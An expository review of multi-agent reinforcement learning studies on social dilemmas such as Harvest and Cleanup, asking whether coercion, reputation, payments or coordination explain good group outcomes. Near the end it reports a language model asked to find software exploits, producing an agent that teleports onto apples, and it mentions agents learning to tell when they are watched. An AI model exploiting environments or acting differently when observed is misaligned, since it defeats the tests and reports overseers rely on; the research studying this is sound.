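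Köster and colleagues wrote the rule for what counts as a violation themselves, but in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents learn it from each other. Whenever an agent has another in range of its beam, firing counts as disapproval and not firing counts as approval. All agents receive a record of these decisions and of what the deciding agent saw. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent sees.

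Vinitsky and colleagues then added a term to each agent's training reward. An agent gains a little when it fires its beam at another agent that its classifier predicts the group would punish, and loses twice as much if the classifier predicts the group would tolerate the target. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. If the target is hit again while marked, it loses 10 points and is removed for another 25 steps.

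They tested these agents in two games where the group has to agree on something as well as share the work. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents can replant berry sites in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and half get 2 for a green one, while every other berry is worth 1. The second game is a variant of Cleanup with two kinds of waste, where the group has to concentrate on cleaning one. In both games, an agent's colour shows what it last planted or cleaned, and agents turn grey if they only eat, so free-riders are easy to recognise.

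Groups with the added reward did better than groups without it across 20 training runs of Allelopathic Harvest and 10 of the Cleanup variant. In Allelopathic Harvest, the most common colour came to occupy more than half of the berry sites on average. Collective return rose in both games, even after subtracting the penalties for being hit and excluding the reward for punishing with the group. Agents that departed from the prevailing pattern were more likely to be hit, which gave them a reason to conform.

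But the agents did not always settle on a pattern that suited them. If they happened to plant a lot of blue early in training and to fire at those who didn't, blue became the norm, although no agent liked blue berries best. Suppose all 16 agents eat the same number of berries. In an all-red field, half of them earn 2 per berry and half earn 1, for an average of 1.5 and an equality of about 0.83. In an all-blue field, everyone earns 1 per berry and equality is 1. The blue group would look fairer, but each member would be following a rule because the others enforce it, and nobody would earn more than in the red field while half would earn less.

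The added reward is for punishing in agreement with the group and contains no term for the others' returns, so the high collective return arises without any built-in concern for the collective. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained with the same design could settle on harmful or unfair norms in other games.

### Threats that work

For a threat to work without anyone carrying it out, the punishment has to be likely enough and costly enough. Let g be what an agent gains by breaking a rule, L what it loses if another agent hits it, and p the probability of a hit. Breaking the rule doesn't pay if

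p × L > g

If an agent normally eats one apple every five steps, a 25-step time-out costs it five apples. A probability of punishment, p, just over 20% is then enough to deter it from taking one forbidden apple. With a fine of 50, p only needs to be just over 2%. The expected number of punishments is p times the number of violations, so if the threat stops all violations, nobody is punished. The group then gets a perfect peace score, even if it might strip the orchard as soon as somebody switched off the beam.

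This is the limiting case, and learning agents don't necessarily reach it. Vinitsky and colleagues found that better outcomes did not come with less punishment. The added reward left the number of hits about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and raised it in the Cleanup variant. Agents in both games also had reason to fire at competitors for food, as in Harvest. Vinitsky and colleagues infer that the agents used the beam differently with the added reward. Neither a count of hits nor the peace metric can show such a change, because both combine shots that enforce a rule with shots that remove a rival.

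Continued learning may also make perfect deterrence hard to sustain. Vinitsky and colleagues normally stopped training the classifiers after a fixed number of steps. When they let training continue in the Cleanup variant, collective return rose sharply early on and then fell quickly. They could not establish why, but one of their suggestions is that once a behaviour has disappeared, the classifiers get no more examples of its punishment and stop classifying it as something the group punishes. The behaviour can then come back. If this is right, deterrence that eliminates a behaviour can wear off, and a few violations may be needed to maintain it.

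We should expect strong coercion to coexist with perfect peace mainly in groups whose policies have stopped changing, such as groups evaluated after training. An agent that learned to avoid the beam a thousand episodes ago will still avoid it, and the evaluation may contain no shots. Peace measured throughout training is more informative, because a drop followed by a recovery would suggest that the agents fought first and later learned to avoid punishment.

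Agents can also put pressure on each other in ways that the peace metric does not count. In the Harvest experiments of *Gossip Agents*, agents form opinions of the neighbours they observe and pass them on, and an agent's reputation affects its training reward. The groups collected more reward from the game and became more peaceful and more sustainable. But a bad reputation does not take an agent out of play, so it does not lower the peace score. The increase in peace may partly reflect agents punishing each other through reputation instead of removal.

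### Enforced altruism in insects

Biologists have had a similar problem with bees. Almost all workers in a honeybee colony give up reproduction and help raise the queen's offspring. They can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but only 0.01–0.1% do so while the colony has a queen. The classic explanation is kinship, since a worker that helps her relatives passes on some of her genes through them.

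In a review, Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, work out how far kinship alone can take us. A worker gains by laying eggs because her own sons are closer relatives than the males they replace. She loses because a colony with fewer active workers raises fewer young. In a large colony where nobody interferes, the gain and the loss balance when the share of workers that lay eggs is

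(1 − r) / (1 + r)

where r is the relatedness between workers. Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, which makes r about 0.3 and the predicted share 54%. Even if the queen mated only once and r was 0.75, the prediction would be 14%. The true figure is hundreds of times lower than kinship predicts.

The missing factor is what biologists call policing. Honeybee workers kill eggs that other workers have laid, so a worker rarely gains by laying them. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp and found that fewer workers lay eggs in species where policing is more effective. In colonies that had lost their queen, where policing stops, they found that about 40% of honeybee workers lay eggs, not far from the 54% predicted from kinship.

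In colonies with a queen, workers lay fewer eggs in species where they are less closely related, but in colonies without a queen the order is reversed. The less related workers lay fewer eggs when there is a queen because policing is stricter in their species. If we inferred motive from those colonies alone, we would wrongly conclude that the most distant relatives were the most willing to make sacrifices for each other. A ranking of trained groups by efficiency or sustainability could mislead us in the same way if the groups differ in how well their members enforce the rules.

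Queenless colonies are imperfect evidence because losing the queen changes more than the policing. The colony is going to die out, and the workers raise a last batch of males before it does. But the selfish option also becomes common in other cases where enforcement fails. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, larvae grow up in sealed cells where adult workers can't control their food, and up to 20% become queens, compared with about 0.01% in honeybees. Workers of some Asian honeybees lay eggs in other colonies that have lost their queen, where the eggs won't be removed.

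The parallel with trained agents has limits. Biologists define altruism by its effects on reproduction, so calling a bee altruistic doesn't imply anything about what it wants. A worker doesn't need to fear the police either, because they mostly attack eggs, and natural selection adjusts workers' behaviour over many generations. Similarly, training can make an agent avoid whatever gets it punished without the agent representing the punishment as a threat. Coercion also doesn't explain all of the altruism in bees. About 60% of honeybee workers in queenless colonies still don't lay eggs, so kinship alone would produce a good deal of altruism, and policing increases it until nearly all workers help.

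### Is punishing a form of cooperation?

One objection is that a group that polices itself is cooperating. Chasing and hitting an offender takes time that the punisher could spend eating, while everyone gains from the offender's better behaviour, including those who never punish. On this view, enforcement contributes to the common good, so the good results of a group that enforces its rules do reflect cooperation.

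The premise often fails, because punishers frequently benefit from punishing. In the late stages of the Harvest experiment, agents that used the beam earned more than agents that didn't, whatever the mix of the two, so they gained more from using it than they lost by spending time aiming. In Vinitsky and colleagues' variant of Cleanup, an agent received 1 point for each shot that its classifier marked as approved, the same as for an apple. These agents may have collected fewer apples because they punished, but punishing didn't reduce the reward they learned from.

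Insect police also benefit from policing, either directly or through their kin, whichever of the explanations below is right. When a queen has mated with several males, workers are more closely related to her sons than to other workers' sons, so killing other workers' eggs favours closer relatives. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, argue that biologists have paid too little attention to another benefit of policing, which is that it prevents egg-laying by workers from making the whole colony less productive. Ratnieks and Wenseleers think relatedness explains part of the pattern but leaves much unexplained. They add that in some species the police lay eggs themselves.

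In laboratory games, people spend their own money to punish selfish players, with no obvious benefit to themselves. Ratnieks and Wenseleers suggest that the benefit probably comes from repeated dealings in ordinary life. An artificial agent could have other reasons to punish at a loss, such as the dislike of unequal returns that Hughes and colleagues built into some of their agents. An agent would count as prosocial if it kept punishing when it could never gain from doing so, and stopped when punishing no longer helped anyone.

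However, that would be a finding about the punisher. An agent that spares apples because it expects to be hit otherwise is coerced, even if the agent with the beam is public-spirited. A group of one public-spirited guard and eleven coerced harvesters can have the same efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace as a group of twelve agents that need no guarding.

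## Good outcomes from self-interest

A group of selfish agents can do well without anyone policing it if whatever helps the group also benefits the agent that does it. Sometimes the rules of the game ensure this, and sometimes it takes repeated dealings, payments or reputation.

### One owner, or a few

In the simplest case, Perolat and colleagues trained a single agent on a small Harvest map where even a random player sometimes eats every apple. The agent's return rose over training, and it learned a nearly optimal route around the map. A lone agent bears the whole loss if it strips a patch, so it has a reason to leave some apples.

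The regrowth rule shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose one apple remains in a patch, and six empty tiles nearby each have a 0.01 probability of regrowing an apple per step. An agent that always leaves the last apple and eats the others as they appear gets about 0.06 apples per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, that stream is worth 0.06 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99), or about 5.9 apples now, while eating the last apple is worth 1. A lone agent should therefore leave the last apple until shortly before the episode ends. If 12 agents split the regrowth equally, each agent's share is worth only about 0.5 apples, so a selfish agent should eat the last apple at once.

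The lone harvester also gets perfect scores for equality and peace, because there is no other agent to earn a different amount or put it in time-out.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) examines the cases between these extremes. Willis and colleagues started with one agent in Melting Pot's version of Harvest and added others one at a time, rewarding each agent only for the apples it collected. The total reward was highest with one agent. With two to four agents, the group still did well in all five training runs, but with five to seven it collapsed. They give the same explanation, that each harvester bears a smaller share of the future loss as the group grows.

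The agents in the groups of two to four had already learned to harvest in smaller groups, so they may have kept some restraint from that earlier training. But they trained for another 9,000 episodes at each group size, and the same amount of training erased the restraint in groups of five. A group of four is far more sustainable than a group of seven, although its members care no more about each other.

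Self-interest did less well in *Sustainability is possible despite greed*, where von der Osten, Kirley and Miller (2017) modelled agents that choose how much effort to put into harvesting a shared resource each round. Only about 7% of the possible effort choices were both sustainable and profitable. Each agent learned from a mixture of its own profit and the state of the resource. Agents that gave most of the weight to profit still learned to harvest sustainably, but agents that gave it all the weight eventually depleted the resource. The paper calls the weight on the resource altruistic, but it need not be under the definition of motive used here, because an agent can value a healthy resource without caring about the others who harvest it.

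### Reciprocity

Agents that share a resource can also make restraint worthwhile by responding to what the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma in *Gossip Agents*, an agent gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. In a single round, an agent always gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating.

Now suppose that two agents play repeatedly, and each cooperates until the other defects, after which it defects for ever. Let δ be the discount factor, the value now of a reward of 1 in the next round. An agent that keeps cooperating gets

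2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

An agent that defects gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if

2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so the condition is δ ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, and at δ = 1/2 the discounted losses add up to 1.

If both agents value the future at least this much, they can cooperate forever. Together they earn 4 per round, the most the game allows, and they split it equally. Neither ever has to retaliate, and neither gives any weight to what the other earns.

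The argument needs a game with no known last round. As Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, agents that know when the game ends will defect in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Even an endless game has many other equilibria, including one in which both agents always defect, so selfish agents may never reach cooperation even though reciprocity can keep it stable.

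In Harvest, the discount factor of 0.99 applies to a single step, but a round of the dilemma lasts as long as the other players take to notice greedy harvesting and respond. At these payoffs, the threat of retaliation is enough to deter greedy harvesting only if the discount factor per round is at least 1/2. It is about 0.90 if the others take 10 steps to respond, but falls to about 0.49 if they take 70.

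The agents also need to know whom to retaliate against. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment in *Gossip Agents*, 15 agents played in groups of five, and the groups changed at random every round. The agents learned to defect consistently when they had no information about their new partners' past behavior.

In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) dealt with these difficulties by giving most of the group a built-in incentive to reciprocate. Each group of five had one "innovator", which learned only from its own reward, and four "imitators", which lost reward when their "niceness" differed from the innovator's. In one version, the researchers defined niceness by hand, as removing waste in Cleanup and as eating apples that had other apples nearby in Harvest. In the other version, the imitators learned to estimate how much the innovator's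 actions helped or harmed their own future returns.

The selfish innovator learned to behave well in both games. In Cleanup, it regularly led several imitators to the river, and the group earned far more than a group of selfish agents. In Harvest, the groups with imitators harvested more sustainably and earned more, while equality stayed high. The selfish groups collected their apples, on average, only a tenth of the way through the episode, whereas steady harvesting would have put the average at the halfway point.

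Eccles and colleagues then put several copies of a trained innovator together in Cleanup, without imitators, and let them continue learning. Cleaning and total reward soon fell, as we would expect if the innovator had cleaned because others followed its example. But the copies were still learning only from their own rewards, which would also have eroded any real concern for others. The decline is therefore much better evidence of which behaviour was rewarded without imitators than of what the innovator was aiming at when they were present.

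The imitators are harder to classify. They give up apples to match the innovator, so they aren't simply maximising what they eat, but they earn the same bonus for matching bad behaviour as good. The experiment shows that one selfish agent can learn to cooperate among four reciprocators, but five selfish agents would still have to discover reciprocity for themselves.

### Payments and contracts

Suppose cleaning the river lowers the cleaner's reward by 1 and raises a harvester's reward by 3 through extra apples. A selfish agent won't clean for nothing. But if the harvester pays the cleaner 2, the cleaner ends up with −1 + 2 = 1 and the harvester with 3 − 2 = 1. Both are better off than if nobody had cleaned, and neither has to care about the other. Any payment between 1 and 3 makes both better off, and a payment of 2 splits the gain equally.

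The payment also raises equality from 0 to 1. If the agent cleaned without being paid, the returns would be −1 and 3, but with the payment they are both 1. Efficiency stays the same because the payment only moves reward from one agent to the other. A paper on agents that pay each other should therefore state whether it calculates equality before or after the payments.

Each agent also needs some assurance that the other will keep its side of the bargain. If the cleaner goes first, the harvester can keep all 3, and if the harvester pays first, the cleaner can take the 2 and stay in the field. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen and colleagues proposed formal contracts to solve this problem. Willis and colleagues describe these contracts as binding agreements that include payments, made by agents in a game with many time steps. They also describe a less formal approach by Yang and colleagues,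 in which an agent gives reward to others to influence what they learn. The method chooses the gifts that most improve the giver's own overall reward, so gifts that look generous are self-interested.

Willis and colleagues object that a contract about individual actions is burdensome to write, since it has to cover every combination of actions in every state of the game. In their alternative, the agents make a single agreement before play begins. Each keeps a proportion s of whatever it earns and divides the rest equally among the others. In the cleaning example, the cleaner bears a proportion s of the cost and receives 1 − s of the harvester's gain, so its return from cleaning is

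−s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 4s

This is positive if s is below 3/4, so a selfish agent will clean if it is entitled to more than a quarter of what the other agent earns.

Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level as the largest s that still makes cooperation the best choice. It indicates how far the agents' interests conflict. The level is 2/3 in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, and 3/4 with the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 that Leibo and colleagues used. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* also reports 3/4 for its prisoner's dilemma, and 2/3 for Chicken and Stag Hunt.

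In larger groups, agents usually have to share much more. The 2025 study by Willis and colleagues took agents that had learned to be selfish and gradually increased the proportion they shared. The study includes two games with seven agents, Melting Pot's versions of Harvest and Cleanup, and the results for one of them show a sharp threshold:

| Proportion each agent kept | Mean total reward | Standard deviation |
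|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | 231 |
| 0.33 | 295 | 171 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 48 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 30 |

Total reward nearly doubled when the proportion kept fell from 0.33 to 0.29, and sharing more brought no further improvement. At 0.29, an agent still gets two and a half times as much from eating an apple as it does when another agent eats one. The agents went through these stages in order, so those that kept 0.29 had also trained for longer than those that kept 0.33, which may explain part of the jump.

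Willis and colleagues distinguish reward transfer from altruism, since an agent shares its reward to give others a reason to help it prosper. But an agent that receives a seventh of everyone's reward under a contract learns from the same numbers as one whose designer wanted it to value all seven agents equally. Only stopping the sharing while the others still needed the river cleaned would show whether either agent had come to care about them.

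### Paying agents in reputation

*Gossip Agents* adds an agent's reputation directly to the reward it learns from:

reward = apples + β × reputation

Reputation runs from −1 to 1, and β is 1. In Harvest, fixed rules determine the reputation each agent assigns to the others. An observer lowers an agent's reputation when it sees the agent eat one of the last two apples in view, and raises it when the agent stands next to such an apple and leaves it. If the observer can see no apples, it lowers the reputation of every agent nearby. Shooting another agent also lowers the shooter's reputation, but only if the target is in good standing.

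Agents that learned without reputation collected about 50 apples each by the end of training, while those with reputation collected more than 110. The average time at which agents ate fell to roughly 260 steps without reputation, but stayed well above that with it. When opinions spread only between agents within five tiles of each other, equality was about as high as without reputation, and peace was higher. When opinions spread to the whole group, return and sustainability were higher still, but equality fell. The paper suggests that this was because an agent with a bad reputation became a target for everyone and found it hard to recover.

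The reputation term is large. An agent that receives 110 apples over 1,000 steps earns 0.11 per step from eating. A reputation of just 0.2 adds 0.2 per step, nearly twice as much. An agent could therefore do better by protecting its reputation than by looking for more apples.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns an agent 1 more per round than cooperating. But the reward the agents learned from also included reputation. In a group of cooperators, an agent that always defects ends up with a reputation near −1 instead of 1, which lowers that reward by 2 per round. It therefore does better by cooperating, and the agents in the experiment cooperated in about 95% of rounds.

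### People playing Cleanup

Reputation also seems to matter when people play these games. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, had 120 people play Cleanup in groups of five and paid them for their points. Each group played seven episodes in which the players had different colours and could see how much everyone had cleaned, and seven in which the other players all looked alike and each player could see only their own contribution. Half the groups played the anonymous episodes first.

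McKee and colleagues also trained artificial agents with a penalty for cleaning less than the group average and a much smaller penalty for cleaning more. In the anonymous condition, the information about who had cleaned was very noisy. A fuller account of the same experiment, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, gives these averages per group and episode:

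| | Identifiable | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| People: points | 1,227 | 982 |
| People: steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 |
| Artificial agents: points | 604 | 339 |
| Artificial agents: steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 |

The human and artificial groups played with different episode lengths and growth rates, so only comparisons within each row are meaningful. People cleaned more and earned more when others could identify them. They also reported caring more about what others thought of their cleaning, averaging 4.03 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.82 when they were anonymous.

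Anonymous groups still did 85% as much cleaning and earned 80% as many points as groups that weren't anonymous, so Hughes, Zhu and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that anonymity "destroys human cooperation in this setting". Some of the remaining cleaning may have been selfish. A player who cleaned a lot while nobody else did collected about 150 apples on average, compared with about 110 for players in groups where nobody cleaned much.

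We also can't attribute the whole difference between the conditions to a wish for a good reputation. Players who could tell each other apart found it easier to take turns, and groups that took turns more earned more. These players could also single out free-riders for punishment, since any player could spend 4 points to take 40 from another. The experiment didn't vary the option to punish, so fear of punishment may account for some of the extra cleaning.

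Hughes, Zhu and colleagues argue that their artificial agents have no pure taste for altruism, because by the end of training the reputation term was small compared with the reward from apples. They think the term mainly helped the agents discover cleaning. But a small term isn't evidence of a weak incentive, because an agent that always does its share incurs no penalty, however severe the penalty for free-riding would be. A better reason to doubt that these agents are altruistic is that the penalty depends on how much an agent cleans compared with the others, not on whether anyone gets to eat.

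### Is a wish for good standing selfish?

*Gossip Agents* describes its agents as self-interested, which is true in the sense that each learns to maximise its own reward. But so does an agent whose training reward is the sum of everyone's apples. If every term in the training reward counts as private gain, then every trained agent is selfish. The term "self-interested" is useful only if it refers to what the agent gets from the game itself, which here means apples.

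On this reading, an agent that wants a good reputation only because it leads to more apples is still selfish. A good reputation can lead to more apples in the Harvest experiment because agents lose standing when they shoot at others with a good reputation, which gives those others some protection from time-outs. People may likewise work to build a good reputation because they expect to benefit later, when others want to keep them in the group.

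The hard case is an agent that would give up apples for good standing even if it never got any apples back. It cares about what the others think of it and not about how they fare, so it is neither selfish in the narrow sense nor prosocial. In *Gossip Agents*, seeking approval often helps the group because the researchers chose rules that mostly reward conduct that does so. But even there, an agent loses standing if others see it in a bare patch that somebody else stripped, and loses none if it eats a patch's last apple out of sight. If stripping patches raised an agent's standing, the same wish for approval would give it a reason to destroy the orchard.

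An agent rewarded for having a good reputation might learn to want to deserve it, since learned goals can differ from training rewards, and wanting that is arguably close to caring about others. Such an agent would spare the last apple even when nobody could see it. The reward in *Gossip Agents* gives no direct reason to do so, and the agents could learn to tell when they are being watched. They all see five tiles in every direction, so each agent can see any agent that can see it.

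## Good outcomes from coordination alone

Punishment, payments and reputation all change what an agent gains by helping the group. Sometimes these incentives aren't needed, because every agent would do its part if it could count on the others to do theirs. The group then only has to settle who does what, which agents can do through expectations, habits or a shared plan, without caring about one another.

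### A dilemma without greed

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can catch hares alone. Suppose one hunter's payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 3 |

These payoffs meet the formal definition of a social dilemma. Joint cooperation beats joint defection (4 against 3) and beats cooperating alone (4 against 0). Defecting is better if the other hunter defects (3 against 0), which is the fear condition. The greed condition does not hold, since a hunter whose partner cooperates gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting.

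Let p be the probability that the other hunter cooperates. A selfish hunter expects 4p from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it should cooperate if p is above 3/4. A hunter that values both payoffs equally expects a joint total of 8p + 3(1 − p) from cooperating and 3p + 6(1 − p) from defecting, so it should cooperate if p is above 3/8. Both kinds of hunter therefore hunt the stag when p is above 3/4 and hares when p is below 3/8, and they behave differently only between those values. We may learn more about the hunters' expectations than about their motives from a pair's total of 8 or 6.

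Some versions of Harvest seem to have the same structure. Guo and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for the three Harvest games in *SocialJax* and found fear but no greed, meaning that an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated. In the open version, a single defector ruined the harvest for everyone because it ate the last apple in each patch.

In *OpenSocialJax*, by contrast, selfish language-model agents earned more in Harvest whatever their teammates did. Both the rules and the agents' policies differ between the two papers. The defectors in *SocialJax* had learned from their own rewards among other agents that stripped patches, so they also stripped patches when placed among cooperators, and lost their own future supply. A cleverer defector might take slightly more than its share and keep the patch alive. The diagram leaves out that option, so it doesn't prove that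 a selfish agent in Harvest has no reason to exploit cooperators.

### Playing against copies

In self-play, every agent runs a copy of the same policy during training or testing, which removes the uncertainty about the partner in the stag hunt. If the policy is to cooperate, the partner cooperates too, so the only choice left is between payoffs of 4 each and 3 each.

Self-play can remove the conflict from a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent would then gain by defecting, whatever the other does. But if a designer has to choose one policy for both agents and judges it by their average return, joint cooperation scores 3, joint defection scores 1, and a policy that has one copy defect while the other cooperates scores 2. The designer should choose cooperation,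 even if the instructions mention only each agent's reward.

The average return is the total return divided by the number of agents, so the policy with the highest average return in self-play also has the highest efficiency (U). With ten agents and 1,000 steps, U is the average return divided by 100.

This depends on judging the policy as a whole. In the training curves that Guo and colleagues report for *SocialJax*, agents trained on individual reward fail to keep the river clean in Clean Up, even though they share a single neural network. Training credits each action only with the reward it brings to the agent that took it, so the network learns not to clean, although all the agents would get more reward if it learned to clean.

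### One program for ten agents

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Víctor Gallego had language models write the policy as a Python function. The function takes the full game state and an agent's number and returns that agent's next action. All ten agents run the same function, but it can use the number to send agent 3 to the river and agent 7 to the orchard.

The model first wrote a program from scratch. After each evaluation in self-play, it saw its own code and the average reward, and wrote an improved version, for three rounds of refinement. In one condition, it also saw the four metrics and their definitions. Gallego ran each condition three times and tested the programs on five random seeds. The results for Cleanup in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* were:

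| Model | Feedback | U (range) | E (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reward only | 1.79 (1.16 to 2.57) | 0.13 (−0.47 to 0.47) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reward and metrics | 2.75 (1.44 to 3.49) | 0.54 (0.33 to 0.67) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reward only | 1.14 (1.04 to 1.32) | −0.47 (−0.66 to −0.11) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reward and metrics | 1.37 (1.16 to 1.73) | 0.09 (−0.15 to 0.55) |

The instructions in both conditions were to maximise per-agent reward, and Gallego presented the metrics as information, not targets. He explains the improvement by arguing that reward alone is ambiguous. It can be low because too few agents clean and the apples stop growing, or because so many clean that the cleaning loses more reward than it gains. Sustainability is low in the first case and equality is low in the second, so the metrics show which way to adjust the program.

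The code fits this explanation. With the metrics, the model wrote a cleaning schedule that sent more agents to the river as pollution rose and moved them to where the cleaning beam would remove the most waste. Without the metrics, it wrote a program in which only four of the ten agents ever cleaned, each at its own fixed pollution level.

In Gathering, where nobody has to clean, the programs divided territory instead. A program written with the metrics assigned each tile to the agent that could reach it soonest, and none of its agents ever fired. One written without them split the map into vertical strips and had rules for chasing and shooting rivals. But the metrics made almost no difference to Gemini's efficiency in Gathering (4.59 against 4.58). Gallego attributes this to the game's unambiguous reward.

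The size of the effect in Cleanup is uncertain because the ranges for Gemini overlap and there were only three runs. In a follow-up from May 2026, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego used the earlier set-up, with the metrics shown, as a baseline. In that baseline, Gemini averaged a U of 1.93 and an E of 0.17, much closer to the earlier results without the metrics than to those with them.

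Whatever caused the improvement, the model rewrote the agents' schedule between rounds, and the agents did not become more considerate. Equality rose because the new schedule happened to divide the burdens and apples more evenly, although equality was not part of the instructions or the agents' rewards.

### Fixed cleaners and rotating cleaners

The follow-up added a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, as a researcher. This model could rewrite the first model's instructions, feedback and helper functions, and it kept the changes that improved a chosen score. The score was efficiency in some runs and the worst-off agent's return in others.

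As already described, Gemini's programs for Cleanup were almost equally efficient under the two scores, but the worst-off agent lost heavily under the first and did well under the second. The difference came from who cleaned. In the best efficiency run, agents with low numbers cleaned first, and higher numbers joined them as pollution rose. Agents 0 and 1 were therefore on cleaning duty for the whole episode. In the best run for the worst-off agent, the program computed each agent's role from

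(agent number + number of completed 50-step periods) mod 10

Roles 1, 4 and 8 were cleaning roles. Over 1,000 steps, every agent held each role twice and so spent 300 steps on cleaning duty.

The researcher model introduced an explicit fairness mechanism in all four Cleanup runs scored on the worst-off agent, and in none of the four scored on efficiency. Three of the mechanisms were rotations. In the fourth, all the agents cleaned together when waste passed 22% of the river and went back to eating when it fell below 8%.

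In the first program, agents 0 and 1 clean because their numbers are low. In the second, the agents take turns according to the remainder in a division. An observer who saw only the play might describe the first two as self-sacrificing and the others as fair-minded. If there is any concern for the worst-off agent here, it is in the score that Gallego chose.

Fairness didn't always need a separate mechanism. In Gathering, where everyone faces the same task, programs optimised for efficiency alone had an average equality (E) of at least 0.96. When Gallego replaced Gemini with a much smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, optimising for the worst-off agent in Cleanup gave a higher efficiency (1.71) than optimising for efficiency (0.87). Each was run only once, so the difference may be chance, but he suggests that the structure of a fair rota helped a weaker model to write a workable program.

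### What a lone deviator would show

Gallego describes the cooperation in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* as the result of joint optimisation, not of individually rational play. The program only has to solve a scheduling problem, because it doesn't need to give each agent a reason to follow it.

Neither study tested whether one agent could do better by departing from the shared program within the rules of the game. A simple test would have nine agents keep that program while the tenth runs another that tries to maximise its own return. If the tenth earns more than it did before, the original arrangement is not a Nash equilibrium, and we should not expect selfish agents to keep to it if they can choose their own programs.

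In Gemini's efficiency programs for Cleanup, the worst-off agent lost 211 points on average, and 182 even in the best efficiency run. Standing still loses no points in Cleanup, so that agent could have raised its return to zero by doing nothing, provided that nobody fined it.

The rotating program passes this easy test, since the worst-off agent earns far more than zero. It might still fail a harder test, which is whether an agent could earn more by skipping its cleaning duty. That agent would have 300 more steps for eating while the two other cleaners continued to work. The river would be somewhat dirtier, but all ten agents would share that loss. The other nine would not retaliate, because the program assigns roles by number and time alone. Skipping would probably earn the agent more, but we would need a trial to find out how much more, or whether the extra waste would stop the apples growing.

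The closest thing to such a trial is an experiment on cheating in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of exploiting the game's software, and one agent then ran the resulting programs against nine agents running ordinary ones. One program teleported its agent directly onto apples. That agent earned 34 points when the others never cleaned and 1,000 when they ran an optimised program that did, so it clearly benefited from their cleaning while doing none itself. But teleporting isn't a legal move, so we can't tell from these scores what ordinary free-riding would earn.

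A deviator test would also leave the question of motive open. If no agent could gain by deviating, even selfish agents would stick to the arrangement, so we shouldn't infer concern for others from their doing so. It would be more interesting if agents kept cleaning when they were free to deviate and would gain by it, but in these studies one program chose for all the agents.

### Conventions without a designer

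Agents that learn separately can also arrive at a shared arrangement. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) studied this with 24 agents in Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting game described earlier. The berries came in five colours, and the agents were in four equal groups, each with a different favourite colour. Berries ripen faster when their colour is more common, so all the agents benefit if they settle on one colour.

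Agents face two obstacles. Early on, an agent that plants a colour may be wasting its time, because too few others will join in. This start-up problem corresponds to fear. Later, when one colour is already common, each agent would rather eat and leave the remaining planting to others. This free-rider problem corresponds to greed.

Köster and colleagues varied the agents' tastes and the starting field to study the problems separately. When all the agents liked the same colour, they still stopped planting once that colour covered about 58% of the sites. With four competing groups, returns were lower and the agents fired at each other more. A large group with one taste helped but didn't guarantee success.

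In a longer experiment, 11 agents preferred red, and the other 13 belonged to three smaller groups. Each group began by planting its own colour. The blue group later switched to planting red, and then the yellow group did too. The agents in these two groups learned only from the berries they ate themselves, and common berries that ripened quickly were worth more to them than rare, slower-ripening berries of their favourite colour. Their switch therefore wasn't a concession to the agents who preferred red, although it looks like one.

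A convention can also keep a group from reaching an outcome that all its members prefer. When Köster and colleagues started the agents in a field of yellow berries, the agents did not replant it with red ones, even if they all preferred red. The first agent to plant red berries would have spent time on plants that ripened slowly.

In Cleanup, the convention settles who cleans and who harvests. Guo and colleagues report that in their version, apples grow only if at least three cooperators clean the river. Suppose there are seven agents. With three cleaning, each cleaner earns 40 and each of the four harvesters earns 100. If any cleaner stops, nobody earns anything, and a harvester that joins the cleaners drops to 40, so no agent gains by changing its role.

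There are 35 ways to choose three cleaners from seven agents, and every one of them is stable with these payoffs. All the agents want to settle on one, but each would rather be a harvester. If they start with two cleaners or fewer, they face the start-up problem, and if they start with four, one cleaner can safely leave. (The numbers are invented, and a real river gets dirty gradually, so the incentive to keep cleaning is rarely this sharp.)

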